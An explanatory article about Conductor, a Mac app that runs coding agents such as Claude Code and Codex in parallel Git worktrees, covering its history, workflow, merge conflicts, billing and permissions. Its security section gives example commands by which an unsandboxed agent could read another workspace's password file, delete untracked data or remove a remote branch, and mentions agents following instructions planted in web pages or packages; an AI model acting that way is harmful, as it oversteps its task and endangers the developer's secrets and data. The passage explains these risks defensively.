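# Conductor: the app for running Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents in parallel

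## What Conductor is and the problem it was built for

Conductor is a Mac app for running several AI coding agents on one software project at once. Each agent works in its own copy of the project, and the app gathers the results so a developer can review them and merge the good ones. Charlie Holtz and Jackson de Campos, friends since Brown University, released it in July 2025. Meta bought their company in November 2026. Conductor (2026) first announced in its release notes that the app would wind down, then updated the same entry to say that it "isn't shutting down."

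The agents come from other companies. Conductor starts them, keeps their work separate and shows what each one is doing. At its release, the app ran only Anthropic's Claude Code. The documentation's *Introduction* now lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. On its hiring page, the company calls this kind of product an "AI orchestrator" and describes it as a new category of software.

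### Agents, repositories and branches

A coding agent is an AI program that reads and edits a codebase, runs commands and works through a task with little supervision. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. Suppose a developer asks for a search box at the top of every page of a website. The model outputs an action, such as opening a file, and the harness carries it out and returns the file's contents. The next action might be an edit or a run of the project's tests, and the harness returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs an answer from the developer. Claude Code can run in a terminal, a window where the user types text commands.

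A loop like that may run for a few minutes or, on a big task, for hours. The developer has little to do in the meantime, so the obvious step is to start a second agent on a second task. The result depends on how the project stores its files, and most software projects use Git.

Git is a version-control program, which means it records the history of a folder. A small website of family recipes, for example, might have one file for the strip at the top of each page (`header.html`), one for the colours and one for the script that loads the recipes. Whenever the developer finishes a piece of work, they save it to Git as a commit, a snapshot of the files with a short message. The files and their recorded history make up the repository. Many developers keep a shared copy on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, and clone (download) it to their own machine.

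The version of the site that visitors see sits on a branch that developers usually name `main`. A branch is a separate line of changes. To add the search box, the developer creates a branch called `search-box` and commits the work there, and `main` stays as it was. Git can then display the difference between the two as a diff:

```diff
  <h1>Family recipes</h1>
- <nav>Home</nav>
+ <nav>Home <input type="search"></nav>
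```

The change removes the line with the minus sign and adds the line with the plus sign. If the diff looks right, the developer opens a pull request on GitHub to propose merging `search-box` into `main`. Colleagues can comment on it and automatic tests can run before anyone accepts it.

Now suppose that someone else, on another branch, has changed the same `<nav>` line to add a button for dark mode, and has merged that change first. Git can't determine which version of the line is right, so it reports a merge conflict and marks the spot. Someone then has to write a line that includes both the button and the search box. This is a nuisance but safe, because both versions are still there to choose from.

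### Two agents in one folder

Two agents in the same folder don't have this protection. A folder has only one branch checked out at a time, so both agents work on the same branch, and their edits are just changes to ordinary files until somebody commits them.

On the recipe site, the first agent is adding dark mode and the second is adding search. Both read `header.html`. The first saves the file with its new button. The second, still working from the text it read a minute earlier, then saves a version with the search box but no button. Git reports no conflict because there are no separate branches to compare. A harness can guard against the simplest form of this problem by refusing to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent last read it. But the first agent may still run the tests while the second has a script half written, get a failure it did not cause, and try to fix code that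 the other agent is still editing. Both tasks also end up in a single diff, so a developer who wants the search box but no longer wants dark mode has to separate the changes by hand.

When Holtz first posted publicly about the app on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one reader asked why anyone needed it when they could open another terminal window and start Claude there (*Show HN*, 2025). Another user replied that this works until two instances make conflicting changes to the same file and both lose track of its state.

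A second complaint in the same discussion was about keeping track of the agents. A Linux user ran each agent in its own window of tmux, a program that keeps several terminal sessions open side by side, and found this manageable at first. With about three or more running, it became very easy to forget one that had paused for confirmation, as agents often do before they run a command. A paused agent gets nothing done, and behind another window it looks much like a busy one. The user wanted a dashboard "of sorts".

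### The makeshift answer

Developers usually work around the first problem by giving each agent its own copy of the repository. Holtz and de Campos describe doing this in *Conductor*, their launch post on the site of their investor, Y Combinator. They cloned their repository into three directories and ran Claude in each, which "felt like driving a Subaru with a jet engine strapped on."

With three clones, each agent has its own files and branch, so the dark-mode agent cannot overwrite the search agent's `header.html`. If the two tasks clash, the developer gets a merge conflict later, which is when they would want to deal with it. But the developer has to create each folder, remember which task is in it, bring it up to date, and delete it afterwards. They also still have three terminal windows to watch.

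Setting up a copy can also take longer than making it. Git copies only what it tracks, and a working project usually depends on things that developers deliberately keep out of Git, such as outside code libraries, which a package manager installs separately, and local settings files, which may hold passwords. A fresh copy of the recipe site might not start until someone adds them. Several people in the Hacker News discussion had run into this. One couldn't use separate copies because there were too many dependencies to reinstall each time. Another, who already kept one branch per terminal window, said this mostly worked but left no clean way to run Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs. All the copies shared one Docker service on the machine.

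These are only a handful of comments from enthusiasts, but they support the founders' account of the problem and come from people with no stake in the company. They also show that a developer who knew Git well could already run two or three agents without buying or installing anything. Conductor offered such a developer relief from the chores and a view of all the agents in one place. The user who had explained the conflicting edits saw it as a nice interface for something people could already do by hand.

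Conductor creates separate copies with Git worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to a single repository. The developer doesn't have to clone the repository repeatedly, but a new worktree, like a new clone, starts without the untracked files.

### Holtz, de Campos and Melty

The two founders met playing ultimate frisbee at Brown. Holtz studied cognitive neuroscience there, according to the company's profile in Y Combinator's *Conductor*. He then worked as a quantitative developer at the hedge fund Point72 and led growth at Replicate, a company that runs AI models for other developers over the internet. De Campos did research at Brown on automated agents that negotiate, then built machine-learning infrastructure at Netflix. His systems picked the artwork that viewers see for their favourite shows, according to the founders' post, Y Combinator's *Melty* (2024). Before starting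 the company, the pair also made Shindig, which Conductor bills as the "first, best, and only way" to host a party from the command line.

They started the company in the summer of 2024 and joined that summer's batch at Y Combinator, an accelerator that invests in groups of very young startups and coaches them for a few months. Their product then was Melty, an open-source code editor with AI built in, which they announced on 2 September 2024, according to the date on Y Combinator's *Melty* (2024). They built it by modifying a copy of the open-source code of VS Code, Microsoft's widely used editor. Conductor's privacy notice of June 2026 still names the company as Melty, Inc., which helps distinguish it from several unrelated businesses also called Conductor.

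In hindsight, Holtz's reasons for building Melty seem to anticipate Conductor. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *AI editor Melty aims to support developers "from terminal to GitHub"*, he wrote that he liked the existing AI tools, but that he and de Campos kept copying code out of Claude, juggling ten chats for one task and committing bugs that caused them trouble later. Melty addressed this by tying the conversation to Git. The project's introductory file describes an editor in which every chat message is a commit. If the AI's third suggestion broke the recipe site, the developer could return both the chat and the code to the second message, or branch off from there and try something else.

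The editor's GitHub repository had about 5,400 stars, which users give to bookmark projects and show interest, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. The same record dates the last code change to 14 November 2024, only ten weeks after the announcement. The founders may have continued working on Melty in private, and Holtz was still appearing as its chief executive the following spring. In *Episode 5* (Dennis and Holtz), a Cloudflare interview that aired on 15 May, evidently in 2025, Holtz described moving Melty from a VS Code extension to a native application and using Git as a database to keep chats and code in step. The team also built Chorus, a Mac app for chatting with AI models.

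Claude Code changed the founders' direction. In June 2025 they began doing most of their own development through it, and they were pleased enough to declare it a member of the team. They say in Y Combinator's launch post that they then wanted to run several copies of it at once. That led to the three clones, and then to Conductor. Melty had put the AI inside an editor where a person works on code. The founders built Conductor on the assumption that agents would write most of the code, while the person assigned tasks and checked the results.

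They built it quickly and for themselves. If the move to Claude Code began in June, the first public version followed in less than seven weeks. De Campos later told the developer Dennis Brotzky that the two of them barely knew React, a common toolkit for building interfaces, when they started on Conductor (*The Conductor Rewrite*, Brotzky, 2026). By the time they spoke, the team had rebuilt the app from scratch to make it faster.

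### July or August 2025

Published accounts give two launch dates for Conductor, both correct because they refer to different events. *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026), a report for The Next Web, puts the launch in July 2025. The Product Hunt tracker hunted.space gives 27 August.

Conductor launched in July 2025, according to the founders' announcement of its sale to Meta. Holtz presented the app on Hacker News on 17 July, and his post (Charlieholtz, *Show HN*) received 228 points. The oldest release in the changelog (Conductor, 2026) is version 0.0.16, from the next day, and the numbering suggests that there were earlier builds the company never listed.

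The August date is when Holtz posted Conductor on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new products and visitors vote on them. Conductor had reached version 0.8.2 the day before, and its changelog lists 21 releases between Holtz's forum post and that morning. The Product Hunt post publicized an app that people had been using for six weeks. Its text, in Product Hunt's *Conductor*, opens almost word for word like the undated Y Combinator launch post. The Y Combinator post mentions a connection to Linear, a service for tracking tasks and bugs, and Conductor added that connection on 25 August. So the Y Combinator post, at least in its present form, was probably also part of the August publicity.

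Users criticized the July version for requesting full read and write access to every repository in their GitHub accounts so that it could clone projects. The first commenter in the Hacker News discussion called anyone who agreed to this insane and noted that the company had published no privacy policy. Another user had hoped for a much simpler tool that would manage worktrees for a repository already on their machine and need no GitHub permissions. Conductor introduced narrower GitHub permissions on 22 July, five days after the post, and support for local repositories a week later.

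## How a task goes from a new workspace to merged code

A Conductor workspace is an isolated copy of a project with its own branch, files, chats and terminal. Developers normally create one for each change they want to review and merge separately.

Suppose the developer of the recipe site wants three improvements: a dark mode that follows the setting on the visitor's computer, a search box that narrows the list of recipes as the visitor types, and a button that sorts the list by cooking time. The developer gives each task to a different agent and runs all three at once. Dark mode requires changes only to the site's colours, but search and sorting both affect the list of recipes, so the agents working on them will independently change the same function.

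### Projects, workspaces and worktrees

The developer first adds the site to Conductor as a project, from a folder on the Mac or from GitHub. According to Conductor's *Isolated workspaces*, a project contains one repository, which can have many workspaces. Each workspace has one branch and one working tree (Git's name for the files on disk), and can run any number of programs, such as a server or a set of tests.

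When the developer asks for a new workspace, Conductor fetches the latest commits from GitHub and starts a branch from the newest version of `main`, even if the developer's own copy is out of date. It then makes a Git worktree and checks out the new branch there. The folder gets the name of a city. The branch gets a proper name once the first chat begins, because Conductor instructs the agent to rename it to match the task. With three workspaces, the recipe site might look like this:

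| Task | Branch | Folder | Ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | `dark-mode` | `~/conductor/workspaces/recipes/nagoya` | 55100–55109 |
| Search | `search-box` | `~/conductor/workspaces/recipes/montreal` | 55110–55119 |
| Sorting | `sort-by-time` | `~/conductor/workspaces/recipes/salvador` | 55120–55129 |

*Conductor.dev + Laravel Herd*, web developer Helge Sverre's article about working with the app, gives the city names and the first port number. The ports matter when the developer runs the site. The original folder, which Conductor calls the repository root, stays where it was.

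Worktrees take up less disk space than the three clones that Holtz and de Campos started with, because all the worktrees of a repository share one copy of the project's history, while each clone has its own. Each worktree has its own copy of the project's files. According to Git's manual, it shares everything else with the repository except a few files, such as `HEAD`, which records the current branch, and the index, which holds the changes that will go into the next commit.

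Because of this sharing, a commit in one workspace is immediately available in the others. The workspaces also share the stash, where Git stores unfinished changes for later, so an agent that takes the latest entry could get another agent's work. Git also prevents the same branch from being checked out in two worktrees at once, so if the developer wants the search code in `nagoya` as well, they have to create a second branch from `search-box`.

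A developer could do this part by hand. For the search task, the commands would be:

```sh
git fetch origin
git worktree add -b search-box ../recipes-search origin/main
```

The first line downloads the latest commits. The second creates the branch `search-box` from GitHub's version of `main` and puts its files in a new folder next to the original. Later, `git worktree list` shows all such folders and `git worktree remove ../recipes-search` deletes the new one.

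Conductor's *Git worktrees* explains that Git provides the separate folders and that, for each one, the app copies local settings, runs set-up commands, shows the diff, follows the pull request and cleans up afterwards. Ordinary Git commands still work inside a workspace. The separation makes development more convenient but offers no security, since an agent can still access the rest of the Mac with the developer's permissions.

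### Why a new workspace often won't run

The three agents' folders still lack the untracked files the site needs to start. Developers use a file called `.gitignore` to list the files Git should ignore. On the recipe site, these might be `.env`, which holds the password for a photo service; `node_modules`, a large folder of outside code; and `data/recipes.sqlite`, a small database for testing.

Sverre had this problem with every new workspace for a site built with Laravel, a toolkit for the programming language PHP. The settings file and packages were missing, the local web server wasn't set up to serve the folder, and the PHP version was wrong. Fixing this took about five minutes each time. An agent that starts in such a folder can edit code but can't test it, and it may spend its time repairing the set-up instead of doing the task. Worktrees in general have this problem, and Anthropic tells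 people who use Claude Code's own worktrees to prepare each one too.

Conductor has two main remedies. The simpler one is "Files to copy", a list of file-name patterns. When Conductor creates a workspace, it looks in the original folder for files that match the list and that Git ignores, and copies them across. The default pattern is `.env*`, so the photo-service password arrives without any effort. To include the test database, the developer can add a file called `.worktreeinclude` to the repository:

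```text
.env*
data/recipes.sqlite
```

The first line is necessary because, according to Conductor's *Files to copy*, a developer's own patterns replace the default. A list with only the database on it would leave the workspaces without their passwords. Files that Git neither tracks nor ignores, such as a new page the developer forgot to commit, don't reach the new workspace.

Copying works well for small, fixed files but badly for something like `node_modules`. For those files, the developer writes a setup script, a list of commands that Conductor runs in each new workspace as soon as the folder exists. The recipe site needs only `npm install`, which downloads the outside code. The company's own script for building Conductor does more. It installs dependencies, creates a separate database for each workspace and makes a custom app icon, according to Conductor's *repo setup*.

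Developers can also have an agent write the script. Conductor's *Configure your project* includes a ready-made prompt with instructions to inspect the repository and save suitable commands in the app's settings.

Those settings have moved, so older guides may be out of date. Sverre keeps the scripts in the repository, with a file called `conductor.json` pointing to them, and recommends committing everything so that colleagues get the same set-up. Conductor later replaced that file with `.conductor/settings.toml`. In a file of guidance for agents, Conductor now warns that workspaces on the Mac don't read either file, so scripts set up through them may never run. The `.worktreeinclude` file still works.

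### Running three copies of the site

The developer will want to see all three changes in a browser. During development, a website runs from a small server on the Mac, and each server listens on a numbered port. Two servers can't normally use the same port, so if the recipe site always starts on port 3000, the first copy works and the second gives an error.

Conductor sets aside ten ports for each workspace and puts the first number in a variable called `CONDUCTOR_PORT`. The developer can then save the start command as an action, an entry in the app's Run menu:

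```sh
npm run dev -- --port "$CONDUCTOR_PORT"
```

The same command now opens dark mode at `localhost:55100`, search at `localhost:55110` and sorting at `localhost:55120`. The other nine ports in each range are for projects that need more than one server. If the recipe data had its own server, for example, it could use `CONDUCTOR_PORT` plus one.

Ports are easier to separate than databases and outside services. Worktrees isolate code but not running programs, and according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), agents still share databases and services unless someone separates those too. If all three copies of the recipe site used one database and the sorting agent changed how cooking times are stored, the search page might break even though nobody had touched its code. Giving each workspace its own copy of `recipes.sqlite` prevents this.

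A database that runs as a separate service takes more work. Sverre's script for MySQL creates a new database named after the workspace, then edits that workspace's `.env` so that the site uses it. This rules out Sverre's usual method of linking every workspace to a single `.env`, so that a password needs updating only once. The article has similar fixes for Docker and for Redis, a store for temporary data, where one workspace can otherwise clear another's cache. Each fix takes a few lines, but the developer first has to realise that something is shared. The first sign may be an odd failure in a workspace where nothing has changed.

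For some projects, running several copies at once on one computer is impractical. Conductor has a "nonconcurrent" setting for these, which stops the running copy whenever the developer starts another. It also has Spotlight testing, which keeps one copy running in the original folder and changes the code it runs. Conductor's *Spotlight testing* recommends this method for projects that only work from that folder, start slowly or use too much memory to run several copies at once.

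To try the search box this way, the developer starts the site in the original folder and clicks the Spotlight button in `montreal`. Conductor makes a temporary commit of that workspace, checks it out in the original folder, and repeats both steps whenever the agent changes a file. Clicking the button in `salvador` replaces the search code with the sorting code. Turning Spotlight off returns the original folder to its earlier state.

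Only one workspace at a time can use Spotlight, so the developer loses the side-by-side comparison. Spotlight copies changes only from the workspace to the original folder, so a fix made in the original folder doesn't reach the workspace. Conductor also copies only tracked files, so it doesn't copy `node_modules`. If the search agent has added a package, the developer has to install it in the original folder as well.

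### Chats and checkpoints

Once the workspace is ready, the developer opens a chat, picks an agent and describes the task. They can also create the workspace from a GitHub or Linear issue. Conductor's *Run multiple Claude Code sessions in parallel* recommends a narrow prompt with the task, the expected outcome, any constraints and a command for checking the result. A prompt for search might tell the agent to filter the recipes as the visitor types, leave the page layout alone and run `npm test` before finishing.

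The developer can attach screenshots, logs or particular files. Each workspace also has a `.context` folder, which Git ignores. An agent can leave notes there for another chat in the same workspace, and they won't end up in the pull request.

Agents sometimes make mistakes, so Conductor saves a snapshot of the workspace, called a checkpoint, for each turn. A turn is one message from the developer and the work that follows. Claude Code and Cursor have checkpoints too, but the company thought they missed some changes. Conductor's *How we built checkpointing* explains that those tools saved a file just before the agent changed it with the built-in editing tool. Agents also change files by running other programs. When the search agent installs a package, for instance, the package manager rewrites the project's list of exact package versions, and undoing the agent's own edits doesn't restore the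 old list.

Conductor's snapshot includes the current commit, the index and all the files in the folder, even new ones that Git doesn't track yet. It uses Git itself to store them:

1. Conductor converts the index and the files into tree objects, Git's internal format for the contents of a folder. It uses a temporary index for the files, so the developer's real one stays as it was.
2. It writes a commit whose message contains the identifiers of all three parts.
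3. It saves that commit under a private ref, a label that sits outside the ordinary branches.

None of this alters the files on disk or appears in the branch's history. The team first considered making an ordinary commit for every turn, but that would have cluttered the history. They eventually gave GPT-5 a specification and a list of the ideas that hadn't worked. It suggested the hidden refs and, by their account, wrote nearly all the script they use.

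The developer goes back by clicking an icon on an earlier message. According to Conductor's *Checkpoints*, this permanently deletes that message and everything after it, and undoes all code changes since then, including any the developer made by hand. The agent can no longer draw on the deleted conversation, which is useful when it keeps pursuing a bad idea. The developer may want to copy anything worth keeping first. The specification covers committed, staged, unstaged and untracked files but doesn't mention ignored ones, so it would be unwise to rely on a checkpoint to restore the test database.

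### From diff to merge

When the dark-mode agent finishes, the developer tries the page in a browser and then opens the diff viewer. If the colours look right but the agent has also rewritten the site's introductory file unnecessarily, the developer can revert that file and keep the rest. If one shade of grey is hard to read, they can comment on the line that sets it and send the comment to the agent, which is more precise than describing the place in the chat. For longer work, Conductor's *Diff viewer* suggests looking at one commit at a time.

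Developers can also click the Review button to have an agent inspect the diff. Conductor's *Review and merge a workspace* advises asking it to look for something specific, such as security problems or missing tests. The developer still has to read the code, and has three diffs to read after running three coding agents.

The Checks tab shows what else may need attention before a workspace's changes are merged. Omid Mogasemi introduced it on the company's blog in *The Checks tab* (2026), explaining that people moving between workspaces needed to see the state of each branch at a glance. The tab lists Git problems such as merge conflicts, the results of automatic tests on GitHub, recent deployments and unanswered comments. Each item comes with a suggested action, such as sending a failed test's log to the agent with a click. Conductor gets most of this information through `gh`, GitHub's command-line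 tool.

The tab also lists the developer's todos, and Conductor blocks merging a workspace until they have ticked off every one. Todos are useful for checks that automatic tests don't cover, such as looking at dark mode on an old phone. Typing `@todos` in the chat gives the agent the list. The block seems to apply only inside Conductor, so a colleague could presumably still merge the pull request on GitHub's website.

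Once the diff looks good, the developer clicks Create PR, and the agent drafts a description of the pull request from the changes. The developer can then read the comments, edit the description and merge on a single page in the app. Conductor added this page in version 0.73.0, in July 2026 (Conductor, *PR page*, 2026). Before that, these steps could require going to GitHub.

After the merge, the developer archives the workspace. Conductor runs an archive script if there is one, then deletes the `nagoya` folder. The script cleans up things outside the folder that would otherwise pile up, such as the separate MySQL databases in Sverre's set-up. If the developer later needs to know why the agent chose a certain colour, they can restore the workspace and its chats from the History pane.

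### Two agents, one function

Dark mode touched only the colours, so it merged cleanly. The other two tasks both involve a function in `recipes.js` that puts the recipes on the page:

```js
function showRecipes(recipes) {
  for (const recipe of recipes) {
    addCard(recipe);
  }
}
```

The search agent changes the second line so that the page shows only `matching(recipes)`. In another folder, the sorting agent changes the same line to use `inOrder(recipes)`. Both versions work, and both pass their tests. The developer merges search first, which causes no trouble because nothing else on `main` has changed that line. Then the Checks tab reports a conflict in `salvador`. When the agent there brings in the new version of `main`, Git marks the spot:

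```text
<<<<<<< HEAD
  for (const recipe of inOrder(recipes)) {
=======
  for (const recipe of matching(recipes)) {
>>>>>>> origin/main
```

The correct resolution uses both, with `inOrder(matching(recipes))`. Conductor's *Workflow* recommends asking an agent to help resolve the conflict, then running the tests and reviewing the diff again. The second review matters because if the agent keeps only its own line, it will remove the search feature, and a test written for sorting will still pass.

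In a shared folder, one of these two lines could have been lost. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that worktrees only postpone such a conflict until the merge, when Git can detect it.

But Git detects only clashes in the text. Suppose the site stored cooking times as words, such as "1 hour". The sorting agent converts them to a number of minutes, because numbers are easier to sort. The search agent has written code that looks for the visitor's words in each recipe, including the cooking time, and this code fails if the cooking time is a number. Git merges the two changes because they are in different places, and the search box stops working. The tests on each branch passed because neither branch had both changes.

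*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. Textual conflicts are the kind Git reports. Build conflicts stop the merged program from compiling, for instance when one agent adds a required input to a function and another writes a new call to the old version. Semantic conflicts, such as the broken search box, are contradictions in what the code assumes, and they can remain even when the build succeeds.

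They measured only the first layer. They took pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time in public repositories, one pair per repository, and replayed the merges. Conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs (19.8%) from the same kind of agent and in 48 of 115 pairs (41.7%) from different kinds, such as Codex and Cursor. In about 42% of the conflicts that Git reported, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted, or both had created the same file with different contents.

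Three workspaces make three pairs. If each pair independently had a 19.8% chance of conflicting, about half of all such trios would have at least one conflict. This estimate is crude and probably too high for a careful developer. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, when agents were much weaker than today's. Xu and colleagues also couldn't tell whether anyone had planned the tasks to be separate, and some pairs may have been rival attempts at the same job. The higher rate for mixed agents comes from only 115 repositories and doesn't show that mixing agents caused the difference.

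Larger changes seem more likely to cause merge conflicts. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into their target branches and found conflicts in 27.67%. The study excluded pull requests that people had already merged, so this figure probably overstates the risk for agents' work in general. About 9.9% of very small changes, with a median of two lines, conflicted, compared with nearly 30% of changes with a median of around 25 lines. A larger change has more lines that can conflict, and it may also take longer to finish, which gives `main` more time to change.

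*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compares worktrees with a simpler method, putting all the agents in one folder and telling them to stay out of each other's files. Worktrees did better in both experiments, in which teams of agents worked without a person reviewing the code. On Commit0-Lite, a test in which agents write software libraries, a single agent scored 53.1%, a team in one folder 56.1% and a team with worktrees 59.1%. The gap between the two methods was wider on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers and the files have no fixed layout at the start. There a single agent scored 57.2%, a team in one folder 55.5% and a team with worktrees 63.3%.

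*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) found hardly any difference between a shared folder and worktrees on Commit0-Lite when four agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the shared folder, agents often ignored the instructions and overwrote each other's work. With worktrees, they couldn't see what the others were doing until the end, when some had already built on incompatible decisions. Merging often failed when a conflict covered several files. The better results in the other experiment may be partly due to how its agents divided and merged the work. Worktrees alone don't make agents' changes fit together. In Conductor a person can step in at the merge, which neither team of agents could count on, but someone still has to divide the tasks sensibly at the start.

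### One workspace or several

Conductor's *Parallel agents* recommends a separate workspace for each task that can be merged into `main` independently, such as a feature, a bug fix or an experiment that the developer may throw away. It recommends a shared workspace when agents need the same branch and the latest version of each other's work. For example, one agent might write the code while another reviews it or repairs the tests, or one might change the frontend while another changes the backend, if neither change is useful without the other.

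When agents share a workspace, two of them can again edit the same file. Checkpoints also become less useful, because a snapshot taken while two agents are working contains both sets of changes, and the developer can't undo them separately. The company's blog post plays this down, partly because its own developers tend to use subagents (helpers that a main agent starts and directs) when a single task needs several agents. It is safer for agents in a shared workspace to take turns, or for one to write while the others only read.

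The main advice for separate workspaces is to avoid giving two of them the same large rewrite "unless you expect merge conflicts". Developers seem to arrive at this rule on their own. In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 participants described dividing code and tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's work. One said that parallel agents became useful once a project had enough room for tasks that don't overlap. Another stuck to one branch at a time because several became too confusing, and a third set no boundaries and resolved the conflicts later.

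On the recipe site, that last approach is fine. The conflict over `showRecipes` affects a single line, and fixing it takes less time than waiting for one task to finish before starting the other. The clash over cooking times is a stronger reason to plan ahead, because it comes without warning. If the developer had known that sorting would change how the site stores its data, they could have merged that change first, then started the search agent from a `main` that already had the numbers.

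## The agents it runs, their permissions, and Conductor Cloud

Conductor has no AI model of its own. On the recipe site, Claude Code, Codex or another harness rewrites `showRecipes`, using the developer's account with its maker. Conductor's *Overview* describes the app as a layer above the harness, and each chat uses one harness and one model. The developer could assign the dark mode task to Claude Code and the search task to Codex, or open a second chat in `montreal` and have Codex review what Claude wrote.

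### From one agent to six

For its first three and a half months, Conductor ran only Claude Code. On 30 September 2025, according to its changelog, it added support for running Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex, cloud services that many large companies already pay for. It added Codex on 31 October, Cursor on 8 June 2026 and OpenCode two weeks later. OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with models from many providers, including models on the developer's own computer.

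By December 2026, the documentation also listed Meta's Muse Code and Google's Antigravity. Conductor probably added both around the time of the sale to Meta or later, since the 23 October release notes give new version numbers only for the four older harnesses.

| Agent | Maker | In Conductor since | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | July 2025 | Claude subscription, API key or cloud provider |
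| Codex | OpenAI | October 2025 | OpenAI subscription, credits or API key |
| Cursor | Cursor | June 2026 | Cursor API key |
| OpenCode | Open-source project | June 2026 | Account with a model provider, or a local model |
| Muse Code | Meta | Late 2026 | Muse Code subscription or Meta API key |
| Antigravity | Google | Late 2026 | Google AI plan or Gemini API key |

An API key is a secret code that lets a program use an online service, usually for a charge that depends on use.

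Some of Conductor's features work only with certain agents. Conductor's *Agent modes* lists checkpoints as supported for Claude Code and Codex but unsupported for Cursor and OpenCode. A developer who gave the sorting task to Cursor would have to undo a bad turn with ordinary Git commands. Only Codex can pursue a "goal", an objective it keeps working towards over many turns without a new prompt each time, and it can do so only in local workspaces.

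Conductor comes with its own copies of Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Muse Code. It warns users not to update these copies themselves, because a newer version might not work with the app. The company therefore has to keep updating them. Between 23 October and 9 November, it moved the bundled Claude Code from version 2.1.308 to 2.1.321. Developers can also point the app to their own installation.

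### Whose subscription pays

Conductor doesn't resell model usage, so the makers of the three recipe-site agents bill the developer. According to Conductor's *FAQ*, the app by default uses the login already saved on the Mac. If the developer has signed in to Claude Code with a Pro or Max subscription (Anthropic's plans for individuals), chats in Conductor use that subscription. Conductor also adds its own instructions to each chat that tell the agent what a workspace is and how to carry out requests such as creating a pull request.

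This can lead to unexpected charges. Many developers keep an Anthropic API key in the `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` variable for other programs. Conductor's *Claude Code* page warns that if the app finds this variable, Claude Code may use the key instead of the subscription. The developer then pays for each request on top of the monthly fee. Typing `/status` in Claude Code shows which account is active and, when available, how much of the allowance remains.

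Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK is a library that lets other programs run the same agent loop as Claude Code. According to Atlas survey's *Claude Agent SDK & Headless Agents* (2026), from 15 June 2026 all use of Claude through the SDK would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan, and would not count towards the plan's ordinary limits. The same would apply to "headless" use, in which a script starts Claude Code without a person typing in the terminal.

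Apidog, a company that makes tools for API developers, adds that subscribers have to opt in to the credit once. When it runs out, requests stop until the next billing cycle, unless the subscriber has agreed to pay for more at API rates. Parallel agents would use up the credit sooner. If each of the three agents used $2 of credit a day, a $20 allowance would run out on the fourth day, while a $200 allowance would last the month.

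It's unclear whether this applies to Conductor. The title of a February 2026 release includes "SDK Memory Leaks", which suggests that the app runs Claude Code through an SDK. But Conductor's page on Claude Code lists a Claude subscription as a way to pay and doesn't mention a separate credit. Atlas survey was also written before the change took effect, and Anthropic may have altered the terms since, so it's worth checking them before running several Claude agents on a subscription.

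OpenAI's position is clearer. On 29 September 2026, Conductor announced a partnership with OpenAI that lets developers connect a ChatGPT plan from the app's settings and use its Codex allowance. Developers could already use a Codex login they had set up outside the app. Either way, the agent maker decides how much use its subscriptions cover in Conductor, so Conductor has little control over a large part of what its users pay.

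### What an agent on the Mac can do

Conductor's *Your first workspace* says that workspaces isolate "development state, not system permissions." A local agent has the same rights as the developer's user account, so it can read the developer's files, run commands and use tools the developer is already signed in to.

Suppose the original copy of the recipe site is in `~/code/recipes`. From its own workspace in `montreal`, the search agent could run any of these commands:

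```sh
cat ../nagoya/.env
rm ~/code/recipes/data/recipes.sqlite
git push origin --delete dark-mode
```

The first prints the photo-service password from the dark-mode workspace. The second deletes the test database from the original folder. Git doesn't track that file, and a checkpoint of `montreal` doesn't cover other folders. The third deletes the dark-mode branch from GitHub, using the developer's login.

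A careless agent might do the second while trying to reset the test data for its own workspace, because a script contains the full path to the original. An agent might also do it by following hostile instructions that someone has planted in a web page it reads or a package it installs.

macOS provides some protection by asking for permission when a program first tries to read certain folders, such as Downloads or Desktop. The prompt may name Conductor, because Conductor started the agent. Conductor's *Security and permissions* advises approving only the access the task needs. Since macOS attaches the permission to the app, approving it for one agent presumably gives the others access to the folder too. The prompts don't protect the recipe site's files if the developer keeps them in an ordinary code folder.

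Developers can also require approval for individual tool calls, such as shell commands, file changes and requests to web pages. Conductor's *Tool Approval + Codex Plan Mode Beta* (2026) announced this setting on 19 March for enterprise customers, who had to email the company to get it. Most agents therefore probably ran commands without asking for approval during the app's first eight months. Conductor's guidance for agents now lists tool approval among the ordinary user settings.

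The main attraction of parallel agents is that the developer can leave them alone, and approval requests interfere with that. If three agents stop before each command, the developer may spend more time granting permission than reviewing code, or may start approving commands without reading them. In the spring, Conductor added a Mac notification for permission requests to make a waiting agent harder to overlook (Conductor, 2026).

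Plan Mode takes less attention. The agent proposes a plan and waits for approval before it edits files. If the search agent planned to replace the test database, the developer could object then. But approving a plan doesn't mean checking every command that follows. Of the four agents in Conductor's comparison, only Claude Code and Codex support Plan Mode.

Claude Code also has its own permission modes. According to Anthropic's SDK documentation, `acceptEdits` mode automatically approves file operations, and `bypassPermissions` mode approves nearly everything that reaches the permission-mode check. Developers can add deny rules, which apply in every mode. A rule against `git push`, for example, would block the third command above, though the agent might find another command that does the same thing. Deny rules should also work in Conductor, since it runs Claude Code itself, but they don't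 apply to Codex chats.

For stronger protection, Conductor suggests running the app on a separate computer or virtual machine. It says in its FAQ that most users have no problems with unsandboxed agents, but gives no figures. That may be true of everyday work, but it isn't very reassuring if the Mac also holds company passwords or customers' data.

### What leaves the Mac

In a local workspace, the agent's requests go directly from the Mac to the model provider. They can include code as well as the developer's messages, because the model needs to see the files it's working on. Chats stay in a folder on the Mac. Conductor's *Privacy* states that the company doesn't access them.

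Conductor collects data about how people use the app. It records events such as creating a workspace or sending a message, along with the model involved, error messages, and the computer's operating system and IP address. PostHog, an analytics company, stores this data.

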